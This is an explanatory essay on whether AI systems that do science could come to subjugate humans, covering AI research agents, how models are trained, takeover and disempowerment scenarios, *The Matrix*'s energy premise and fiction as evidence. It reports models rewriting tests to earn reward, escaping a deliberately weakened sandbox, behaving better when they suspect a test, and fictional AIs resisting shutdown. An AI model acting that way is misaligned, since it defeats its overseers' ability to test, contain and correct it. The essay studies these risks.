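# Could AI systems that do science come to subjugate humans? The Matrix, the evidence and the available assurances

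## What AI research systems do, and what subjugation would mean

An AI research system is an AI system that carries out part of scientific work, such as proposing hypotheses, proving theorems or running experiments. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, begins its history with programs of the 1970s and 1980s such as BACON, which searched for simple numerical laws linking two variables. Human scientists wrote every rule those programs followed, whereas current systems learn from data. Some current systems have answered questions that specialists had left open for decades.

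The success of AI research systems has revived an old fear, familiar from the film *The Matrix* (1999), that machines clever enough to do science might end up ruling people. Whether the fear is reasonable depends on which systems are meant and what "ruling" would involve, and discussions often leave both vague.

### Three kinds of research system

The simplest kind is the single-purpose tool. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence in minutes, replacing months or years of laboratory work. Jedlička describes newer tools, including two from 2025. SMI-TED was trained on 91 million molecular sequences to predict the properties of molecules. Centaur was trained on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments to predict how people will behave in new experiments.

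*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool precisely. A scientist picks a set of inputs with known outputs, and training searches for the function with the smallest average error over that set. After training, the tool produces an output for each new input and then stops.

An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. In the scheme of Wei and colleagues, people give it a goal and a set of tools, and it chooses the sequence of actions. For example, in a project whose results were published in February 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, connected its model GPT-5 to a laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments that arrive as software instructions. The task was to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture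 of cell machinery, without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 analysed the data and designed the next batch. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), six rounds covered more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of production by 40% compared with the best earlier method. The accompanying technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27% rise in the amount of protein per litre. People still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents, and the result covers one protein in one type of mixture.

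AI agents that do mathematics don't need robots. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, produced by an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to a *Scientific American* report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT's "Pro" mode. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

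Some AI research systems are large teams of agents. The best-known case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The company had first used nearly 100 agents on a related problem for about 50 hours. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the larger team then needed 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, and that another model spent 17 more hours converting the proof into a form that a computer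 can check. In November 2026, 1,000 agents running on a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did the same for an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

How much of this work counts as "autonomous" is partly a matter of taste. Wei and colleagues reserve their third level of autonomy for systems that run the whole cycle of discovery with minimal human help. They include Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system that proposed an existing drug for an eye disease. Jedlička describes the same two systems but stresses that human experts oversaw them. It seems safer to ignore the label and look at who did what. In all the cases above, people chose the question. OpenAI's staff, for instance, chose Navier–Stokes because they had heard rumours that two researchers had resolved a related problem.

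### How developers make such a system

Tools like AlphaFold learn from scientific data alone. The agents run on large language models, and those take shape in stages.

The first is pretraining. A model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and in pretraining it learns to predict very large amounts of text, one fragment of a word at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next, which is far larger for a confident wrong guess than for a hesitant one. It shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Over trillions of fragments, the model absorbs a great deal of grammar, fact and method, because these help with prediction, and it will continue a ransom note as readily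 as a physics paper.

In post-training, developers narrow that down by training the model further on examples of how they want an assistant to behave, and on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better.

Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. The model makes many attempts at the same problem, usually writing pages of reasoning before each answer, and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a set of tests if the answer is a computer program, or a proof-checking program if it is a proof. Training then raises the probability of whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. This requires a way to recognise a solution, but nobody has to know how to find one. That is a large part of why models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where solutions are easy to check.

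The last component is access to tools. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers surround it with software that scans the text for commands, such as running code, opening a web page or sending 384 mixtures to the robots. The software carries out the commands and feeds the results back to the model as more text. A model that runs in this loop is an agent, and many copies that exchange messages form a team.

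Developers choose the text, the examples and the grader, but no one writes down the system's aims at any point in this process. The system's behaviour results from the training.

### Why an able system can still be misaligned

Alignment is the question of whether an AI system's behaviour and aims fit what its developers and users intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or broken. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever a program passes its tests. The model can earn the reward by repairing the program or by quietly rewriting the tests. If the grader cannot distinguish between the two, training strengthens both, and a more skilful model will be better at both. The grader measures ability, and training conveys the developers' intentions only as far as the grader captures them.

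Developers can therefore measure ability and tendency separately, and one can rise while the other falls. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On ability, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 finished, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that physicists had left undone since 2003 because it was too laborious. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searching for security flaws.

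To measure its models' tendency to overstep limits, Anthropic put them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside it. The company had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, the most capable of the three, in 3.1%. Training doesn't guarantee that more capable models will overstep less. The 5.2 models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic concedes that this suspicion makes their conduct in real settings harder to predict.

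### Four outcomes that people run together

Subjugation here means that humans survive but are controlled by AI systems and cannot free themselves. People who rely heavily on machines, and could stop if they accepted some losses, are dependent but not subjugated. The humans in *The Matrix*, who live out their lives in a simulation that the machines maintain, meet all three conditions.

Extinction is a different outcome from subjugation, though both could begin with a takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. A system indifferent to people could cause their extinction as a side effect of a project that used up what they need to live. Subjugation would require someone or something to keep feeding and guarding the captives, and to have a reason to do so. An argument that advanced AI might kill everyone is therefore not enough to show that it might enslave anyone,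 though many popular accounts move from one claim to the other.

Both are forms of disempowerment, which is any lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Disempowerment can also happen gradually, without a seizure of power. Companies, ministries and households might each hand decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster or better, until people no longer understand the decisions well enough to take them back. This could happen even if every system did what its users asked. Science is a small-scale example of how this might start. Wei and colleagues expect scientists to move from carrying out research to setting its goals and checking its results. Scientists would not lose control this way as long as they really checked the results. But according to Mint, mathematicians have already complained that hundreds of papers at once are slow to verify, and that AI-generated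 solutions may not be clear enough for others to build on.

The remaining outcome is domination by the people who control AI, in which a government, a company or a small group uses obedient systems to watch, persuade or coerce everybody else. The scheme depends on that obedience, and the AI may be perfectly aligned with its developers. Alignment research bears directly on the danger of a takeover by AI systems, but it gives no protection in this case and could make matters worse. The people being dominated might hardly feel the difference from subjugation by machines, but the remedies have little in common. This outcome calls for limits on who may command AI systems, rather than the better training and containment needed to prevent a takeover by the systems themselves.

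### Ability, motive and opportunity

Any subjugation by AI systems would need three things: the ability to bring it about, a motive or a trained tendency to do so, and an opportunity. Since all three are necessary, the chance of subjugation can be no higher than the product

P(ability) × P(motive, given ability) × P(opportunity, given both).

Nobody can fill in these numbers with much confidence. The formula is still useful because it shows that strong evidence on one factor leaves the others open. Experts usually forecast a single figure for the product of all the factors, or for a related outcome such as extinction, without saying which factor they doubt.

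Scientific results are evidence of only some of the abilities that subjugation would require. The Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence that thousands of agents can stay coordinated on one hard problem for days, but little evidence about whether they could keep a power grid running against the will of its engineers. Tests of hacking and persuasion measure skills closer to those needed to control people. Help Net Security describes an Anthropic test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Jedlička cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, now several generations old, was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal data about the people it was addressing.

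Motive is the most disputed of the three. The factor also includes "trained tendency" because a system might act to gain control without wanting anything in the human sense. If training has rewarded getting past obstacles, a system may treat a human with an off switch as another obstacle. Theoretical arguments, experiments that place models in tempting situations, and incidents in which agents have overstepped their instructions all bear on this factor. Fiction is the least reliable guide to it, since a screenwriter can give the machines whatever motive the plot needs.

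Opportunity depends on what people connect a system to, what permissions they give it and how closely they watch it. Evidence about opportunity comes from how companies and laboratories run these systems, from incidents, and from laws and developers' rules. The Navier–Stokes agents ran code and used online material stored in advance, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. GPT-5 could send designs to Ginkgo's robots only through a program that validated each one first. As OpenAI describes it, that program checked whether the robots could physically carry out the experiment, which does not establish whether they should.

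The three factors also reinforce one another. An able system can find gaps in its confinement that a weaker one would miss. People also have a reason to give a capable system more access, because it can then do more useful work. GPT-5, for example, proposed many mixtures that beat the previous best as soon as its developers had given it a computer and a web browser.

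## Would machines have a reason to keep humans, as in The Matrix?

*The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by the Wachowskis, follows a computer programmer called Neo, who learns that the city he lives in is a simulation. The real year is about 2199. Humanity has lost a war against intelligent machines, and most people lie in pods, where the machines grow and feed them and draw off their electricity and body heat. The simulation, called the Matrix, occupies the captives' minds so that they don't resist. A few free humans survive underground, and one of them, Morpheus, explains all this to Neo.

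*The Second Renaissance*, a two-part short in the animated collection *The Animatrix* (2003), explains how the world of *The Matrix* came about. Humans build robot servants. In 2090 one robot kills its owner, who had threatened it. The robot pleads self-defence, but the court rejects the plea. Riots follow, and governments set out to destroy every robot. The surviving robots establish a nation called Zero One, whose industry soon outcompetes the human economies. The United Nations refuses it membership, blockades it and attacks it with nuclear weapons. When humans are losing the war that follows, their leaders darken the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. The machines use their human prisoners as an energy source instead and win the war.

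The machines in The Matrix have a fairly clear reason to fight humans, who attack them first, but it is harder to see why they then feed their defeated enemies for generations. The films' explanation is that the machines use humans as a source of energy.

### The rumour about processors

Many fans believe that early drafts of the film gave the machines a better reason to keep humans, which was to use their brains as computer processors. According to this story, the humans became batteries after an executive decided that audiences wouldn't follow the original idea. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, calls this one of the "persistent rumors" about the film. The entertainment site Game Rant repeats it, qualified with "apparently".

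The best evidence for it is Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath". The Independent's *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman* says the story was commissioned for the online publicity campaign before the film came out, and *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*, by the blogger JWE, adds that Gaiman wrote it after reading the script. According to the plot summary in *Matrix Comics*, on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, the narrator discovers that he and everyone he knows are processors, or "just cheap memory chips", for a computer the size of the world, and that a missile has knocked out 200,000 of them.

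Gaiman may have found this in the script, or he may have thought of it himself, since the idea was already around. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, published years before the film, AIs secretly borrow processing power from human brains. Jim F. (1999), in *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*, pointed out the likeness on a mailing list ten days after the film's American release. He was replying to a viewer who had come up with the processor version independently to fix the plot. The screenwriter John August also suggests "organic CPUs" as a fix. The film's cinematographer, Bill Pope, spoke of batteries when he described the premise to ASC, the magazine site of the American Society of Cinematographers.

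That is weak evidence. The story remains a rumour without a draft of the script or a statement from the Wachowskis, and viewers could easily have started it because it makes more sense than the film does.

### What a human body yields as a power source

Morpheus tells Neo that a person produces more electricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 0.29 watt-hours.) The battery comparison doesn't specify an amount of energy, because batteries of the same voltage can store very different amounts. Morpheus also gives no time period for the heat. If he means per day, it is about 7.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and a person would have to eat about 6,300 kcal of food a day to produce it. Wheeler cites a more realistic estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day, or about 1.8 to 2.9 kWh.

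Putting the captives on exercise bikes would work better than the machines' method in the film, so it gives a generous estimate of the power humans could supply. Someone who pedals at a steady 75 watts for 8 hours produces 0.6 kWh. A person working that hard eats about 3,000 kcal a day, or 3.5 kWh, so even with a perfect generator, only about 17% of the food energy becomes electricity. The share is this low because muscles are only about 25% efficient and the body also needs fuel for the 16 hours off the bike.

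One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, comes to 24 million kWh a day. At 0.6 kWh each, that takes 40 million people:

24,000,000 kWh ÷ 0.6 kWh = 40,000,000.

Together the 40 million cyclists would eat 140 million kWh of food a day, or a continuous 5.8 gigawatts. If the machines instead burned that food in an ordinary power station at 35% efficiency, they would get about 2 gigawatts, twice what the cyclists would produce, without having to guard anyone.

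The pods would yield less electricity than the bikes. A body at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, but at a low temperature, which limits how much of it any engine can turn into electricity. The maximum fraction is 1 minus the ratio of the colder temperature to the warmer one, measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37°C in a room at 20°C, that is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%. Each captive would supply at most 5.5 watts, so a gigawatt would take some 180 million of them. If the darkened sky had cooled the surroundings to −20°C, the limit would rise to about 18%, still half of what the power station gets from the same food.

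The machines would also have to feed their captives, and Game Rant notes that they cannot grow food without sunlight. In the film they liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, according to the Library of Social Science's transcript of Morpheus's speech. This would supply only a small part of the food needed. An adult body contains perhaps 12 kilograms of fat and 10 of protein, worth about 150,000 kcal, which would feed one cyclist for seven weeks, while each captive eats for years before dying.

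If the machines' real power source is the "form of fusion" that Morpheus mentions, as some viewers believe, the captives are pointless. Suppose the machines used fusion to light indoor crops for them. Crops store about 1% of the light they receive as edible energy, and pedalling would recover 17% of that, so the humans would return less than 0.2% of the energy the machines put in. As Wheeler remarks, even a machine set on using animals could do better with cows, which live on vegetation and don't rebel.

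The idea still holds people's attention. In a mock advert from February 2026, the Belgian company AiCandy imagined that jobless people in 2036 would pedal in gyms to power AI. The advert passed 4 million views, according to The Indian Express' *Would you cycle to power AI?*, and a US senator said it didn't quite feel like a parody. At 10 cents per kWh, a full day on one of those bikes would produce 6 cents' worth of electricity.

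### Humans as workers

Labour is a more serious motive than body heat, because people are more useful as workers than as heat sources. The processor rumour also treats humans as labour, since August's version depends on human brains being able to do something the machines can't. That seems unlikely in the film, because machines that can simulate an entire civilisation presumably have enough computing power. In the real world, human brains can still do some things that machines can't, though fewer each year in science. Brains also take two decades to train and can't be copied, whereas OpenAI could put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem at once.

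Tim Coulson, a zoologist at Oxford, argued in a November 2026 essay for *The European* that AI systems would have a reason to keep humans for their labour. The newsletter writer Leo Hohmann, a strongly partisan source, relays the essay's argument, partly through a report in *The Express*. Coulson says "it would be daft to wipe us out" because AI systems need people to maintain data centres and power supplies and to build new machines. He fears that they would instead domesticate people, as people domesticated farm animals. People would first come to rely on AI for dull everyday tasks. AI systems would then ask people to do jobs the systems couldn't do, and in time the requests would become orders. Coulson also suggests that *The Matrix* may be turning into a documentary, and imagines people on treadmills and rowing machines connected to the grid.

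The treadmills fail for the reasons above, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on them. Its premise, that machines still need human work, is true today. Even in the automated laboratory that GPT-5 directed, people had to handle the reagents, and chip factories, mines and power grids need far more human work than that. The argument's weakness is that it holds only for as long as machines need people.

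One might reply that machines would always have some use for human workers, even if they became better at everything. Economists have a respectable argument for this, the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade. Suppose that in one hour a machine can prove 100 theorems or repair 10 cables, while a person can prove one theorem or repair one cable. In the time each takes to repair a cable, the machine could prove ten theorems, but the person could prove only one. Total output is therefore higher if the person does the repairs. Each hour the person spends on them saves a tenth of an hour of machine time, and whoever runs the machine gains by paying the person anything less than that time is worth.

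But a tenth of a machine-hour may be worth very little. If a machine costs $20 an hour to run, the person's work is worth up to $2 an hour. If the cost falls to 20 cents, the person's work is worth at most 2 cents an hour, or 16 cents for an eight-hour day, which would not buy a day's rice. Comparative advantage guarantees that some mutually useful wage exists, but not that anyone can live on it. This hardly matters in Ricardo's setting, where neither country can manufacture more workers. Factories, however, can keep producing machines until an hour of machine time costs little more than the materials and electricity it requires.

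Something like this happened to horses. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could surely still have pulled some loads in 1960, freeing tractors for other work, but what the horses added was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

The comparison with horses has limits. Unlike horses, people own land, companies and machines, and could live well from these without wages. People may also keep paying for things they want from a human, such as a live concert or a priest's blessing. Those are good reasons to think that cheap machine labour needn't impoverish everyone. But both depend on people keeping their property and freedom, so they have little bearing on whether machines that had seized power would want human workers.

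Human labour would be worth so little to such machines that they would have no reason to pay workers or enslave them. A slaveholder has to pay for food, housing and guards, and loses money if the captives' work is worth less than that. The most pessimistic wage forecasts are therefore evidence against a future of forced labour, but not evidence that people would survive.

### How long machines would need people

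Forced labour would make sense only during a period when AI systems were powerful enough to control people but could not yet replace them as workers. If machines could run mines, factories and power stations before they could overpower anyone, there would be no such period.

If AI systems did depend on humans for a time, the length of that time would depend mostly on how fast they could build robots. An AI system that could outmanoeuvre every government could presumably also design a good robot, but it would still have to build them in enormous numbers. Starting from a million capable robots and doubling the number every year, it would take about ten years to reach a billion. If the number doubled every three years, it would take about thirty. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones, but they suggest that the dependence Coulson describes would be temporary, though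 it might last for much of a person's life.

Even in that phase, slavery looks inefficient. People already build data centres and repair power lines for ordinary pay, with no guards. A system that needed their work, and had money or could get it, would do better to keep that arrangement, since frightened workers sabotage things. People would also have leverage, because they could stop deliveries of chips and fuel. A more likely danger in this period is the undramatic part of Coulson's story, in which people follow an AI system's requests because doing so is convenient and pays well, and don't notice when they have lost the practical ability to refuse. This gradual disempowerment could happen without the machines wanting to keep anyone captive.

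Farm animals are an awkward precedent for Coulson's conclusion. Humans have kept cattle for thousands of years because that was the cheapest way to get beef and milk, but they largely stopped keeping oxen for ploughing wherever tractors became affordable. Domestication therefore lasts only as long as the animal supplies something its keeper cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. For a machine that could do the same work as humans, human labour would be more like an ox's ploughing than a cow's milk.

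### Hostages, specimens and wards

Machines might keep people for reasons other than work, such as to use them as hostages. If some humans could still destroy the machines' power supply, holding other humans near it would discourage an attack. This motive makes sense only if the machines face an opponent who cares about the hostages and can do them serious harm. Once the machines had won completely, as they nearly have in the film, there would be nobody left to deter. The motive could last longer if there were several rival AI systems and one of them valued human lives. Even then, a hostage-taker would need only enough captives to make its threat effective.

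A second possible motive is curiosity, which is somewhat plausible for AI systems built to do science. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reports a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could turn humanity into a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo. Humans would be worth studying as the only species known to have built a technological civilisation. But curiosity doesn't explain keeping the whole population captive. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and the model Centaur learned to predict human choices from data on 60,000 volunteers. Studying rare diseases or the behaviour of whole cities would require more people, but at some point adding more would teach very little. A zoo would also subjugate the people kept in it without helping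 anyone else.

The remaining motive is misguided care, and the classic example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947). Robots arrive in a small town under orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They sincerely try to do this and want nothing in return. They take over the housework, then forbid one activity after another because nearly everything carries some risk. People who are unhappy about this receive treatment until they are happy.

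The calculations above do not count against this motive, because the robots do not keep people for their energy or labor, or as a means to anything else. Wheeler defends *The Matrix* by proposing a similar motive. In the sequels, the machines' law requires any program without a purpose to be deleted. Wheeler suggests that many machines did not want to commit genocide, and that calling humans a power source gave every human an official purpose. On this reading, the need for energy is a legal fiction, and the machines keep humans because enough machines want them to live. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, also says that the first version was a perfect world meant to make everyone happy, and that the captives rejected it.

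Misguided care is also the motive that best fits how developers make AI systems. They try to train systems to prevent harm, and a grader that counted injuries, or asked people how content they were, would give full marks to a system that kept everyone in padded rooms. But this outcome requires a rather specific failure. Training would have to make a system protect human lives, which is hard, without making it respect human choices, which developers also work on. Overprotective systems annoy their users, so developers have a good chance of noticing the fault while they can still correct it. That chance would be smaller if a system deferred to people only because they could overrule it, since its behaviour would then change only when they could no longer correct it.

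Care is the only one of these motives that could plausibly keep everyone captive indefinitely, and it would arise only if alignment nearly succeeded. Labour and hostage-taking could each give an AI system a reason to keep people for a time, curiosity could give it a reason to keep a few thousand, and energy gives it none. A system that had seized power without any concern for people would most likely have no reason to build the pods. It would have no reason to leave people their farmland or electricity either. The flaws in the film's premise therefore make subjugation less likely but don't reduce the risk of extinction.

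## Why stories are weak evidence about AI, and what they can still show

The human power plant in *The Matrix* fails on arithmetic, but a better-researched film might have a workable premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2007 that counting such a film as even weak evidence about the future would be a mistake. He called this generalising from fictional evidence, which means reasoning from events in a story as though somebody had observed them.

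### The case against fictional evidence

Stories are weak evidence about AI because storytellers choose events that are exciting and make them only as plausible as the audience demands. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. That may be far more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but few people would pay to watch it.

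In Yudkowsky's view, a story also cannot express uncertainty, so discounting the drama is not enough. A forecaster can give an event a 30% chance or admit to having no idea, but a screenwriter has to decide what happens and present each guess to the audience as fact. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. The second film gives the date on which Skynet becomes self-aware as 29 August 1997.

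Details also cost probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the relevant rule in a 1983 paper: the chance that two things are both true can't exceed the chance of either one alone. Suppose a story contains five details, each 70% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or 17%. With ten such details it falls below 3%. In practice details often come together (a world with robot factories is more likely to have robot soldiers), so the true figure may well be higher than 17%. It still can't exceed 70%, however neatly the details fit.

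People tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though its scenario is one of the ways the first could happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

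Yudkowsky adds that anyone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped most of the work needed to single out that scenario. Picking one possibility from a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, each of which halves the field. Yudkowsky's illustrative figure for the *Matrix* scenario is 100 bits, of which 98 should go into showing that it deserves a question of its own. Those 98 bits would narrow the field to four possibilities. The film presents one of the four without any of that evidence.

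In the last step, audiences treat the films as precedents, though hardly anyone takes them for prophecy. People respond to a proposal about AI by asking whether the same thing led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that war had happened. The story also leads them to ask whether humans or machines would win, instead of what kinds of AI someone might build.

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. People would probably have written stories about rebellious machines whether or not AI could come to subjugate humans. A Royal Society account of AI narratives traces the imagining of intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and predates programmable electronic computers, manufactured workers wipe out humanity. According to Reviews in History, the literary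 scholar Kanta Dihal argues that uprising stories draw on much older accounts of people used as tools. *The Second Renaissance*, in which the conflict begins when a robot servant kills its owner, fits that reading well. If Dihal is right, the number of such stories owes a good deal to the history of slavery and is very weak evidence about software.

### How the stories go wrong

One recurring distortion is that the machines are usually malicious, because a villain needs a motive that an actor can perform. In *The Matrix*, for example, Agent Smith compares humanity to a plague. A system that harmed people because they were in the way would be much harder to write dialogue for, but just as dangerous.

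AIs in films also tend to have human bodies, which give filmmakers something to show. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risks, points out that a human shape would be inefficient for a killing machine. The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no bodies.

Stories also usually feature a long and fairly even war against a single rebel machine. One enemy is easier to follow than thousands of copies spread over several companies' data centres, and it gives the heroes a single target. This plot also excludes gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no rebel and no battle.

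Finally, the humans usually win, or at least keep a resistance going, which makes a takeover look easier to reverse. The machines' spontaneous hatred distorts in the opposite direction, by making a takeover look more likely than it is. So a reader can't correct for fiction by worrying more or less by some fixed amount.

### What the Terminator films get right

Some people who take the danger seriously think their colleagues are too embarrassed by comparisons with Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. The fullest defence of the comparison comes from skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argues that critics are wrong to say the films depict a malicious AI. In the first film, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Hatred is not part of either explanation.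 HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, likewise turns on its crew when they discuss disconnecting it, because it believes this would endanger the mission.

AISafety.info also credits the Terminator films with showing arms-race pressure, since competition makes the rise of Skynet hard to avoid. But it recommends treating such comparisons as "illustrations rather than arguments".

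skluug readily concedes the time travel, and agrees that the war is too fair. The machines never do anything especially clever, presumably because there would be no film if humans stood no chance. On that point, skluug says, the real danger would be "worse than Terminator". The central idea survives these concessions: people may build something more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. skluug calls it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the likeness just because the films seem silly, and short-sighted too, since the audience will be suspicious if the danger then described sounds exactly like *Terminator*.

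That seems right as a point about communication. But if a screenwriter and a researcher agree that an AI might resist being switched off, their agreement is evidence only if the screenwriter had some way of knowing. The same writer could have made Skynet accept being shut down. skluug replies that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so. Perhaps they do, but then the writers had a reason, and it makes more sense to examine that reason than to cite the number of films.

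Films can draw attention to a risk without being evidence of it, as happened with asteroids. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* attracted wide attention around the time that work on asteroid defence was winning political support. The films may well have helped, but the evidence that justified the work came from craters, telescope surveys and a comet that astronomers had watched hit Jupiter.

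### Stories as thought experiments

A story can be useful without predicting anything. In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", a robot must not harm humans, but telling people the truth would hurt them and withholding it would hurt them too. The story is a counterexample to the belief that "never harm a human" is a complete instruction. The counterexample holds even if nobody ever builds such a robot, because a counterexample to a general rule only has to be coherent. The story of King Midas is likewise a counterexample to the assumption that getting exactly what one asked for is the same as getting what one wanted.

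*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more broadly that fiction opens far-fetched scenarios to public reasoning, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider those that deserve attention. The pods in *The Matrix* are a good example of an unfounded fear, since the film's premise is specific enough for anyone to reject using simple arithmetic.

A reasonable test of a story is to restate its point without the characters and see whether anything is left to check. "Liar!" passes, because the gap in the rule would remain even if Asimov had given the story a happy ending. Skynet's resistance to being switched off passes in part, since researchers can examine by argument and experiment whether a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Skynet's war fails the test. Its length, weapons and outcome rest only on the writers' decisions, and the audience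 would have drawn a different lesson if the writers had decided differently.

### What the films do to public opinion

The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is partly a claim about psychology. Researchers have since collected evidence on it, and the results are less dramatic than either side might expect.

The stories are familiar. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the ideas in 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four hopes and four matching fears. The hope of dominance, for instance, is paired with the fear of an uprising. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal) reports a representative British survey that asked 1,078 people about all eight. For the uprising, 44% had heard the idea, 45% were concerned about it, 30% thought it likely and 16% thought it unlikely. But the survey's wording was only that AI might enable computers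 "to become more powerful than us", and a person could agree with that without expecting a revolt.

Of the 622 people in that survey who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,936 adults in the United States, 11% of whom named science fiction when asked what first came to mind when they thought about AI.

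The effect on opinions is harder to find. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again six months later. The amount of science fiction people watched did not by itself predict a change in their support for AI, although following technology news predicted a rise. The association between watching science fiction and supporting AI was more positive among people who followed technology news, and more negative among those who often talked about technology with friends and family.

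An experiment in the survey's first round suggests the same. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned respondents to see different pictures and short texts. Pictures of a Terminator and of Ultron, a murderous AI from the Marvel films, had no clear effect by themselves. Respondents who saw them with a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" showed the lowest support of any group, 2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw a hopeful sentence with pictures of Alexa and Siri showed the highest, 2.70. Seeing a picture briefly is very different from growing up with the films, so the experiment can't rule out a slow effect over many years.

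The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons to look for an effect on policy views, and described their results on Good Authority, a political science site. Overall, neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor asking about science fiction films first changed opposition. But people who had seen a great many such films opposed the weapons more, and more strongly still when the film questions came first.

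Even that link is hard to interpret, because people choose what they watch. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary findings that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots, but perhaps they watched those films because they already liked robots.

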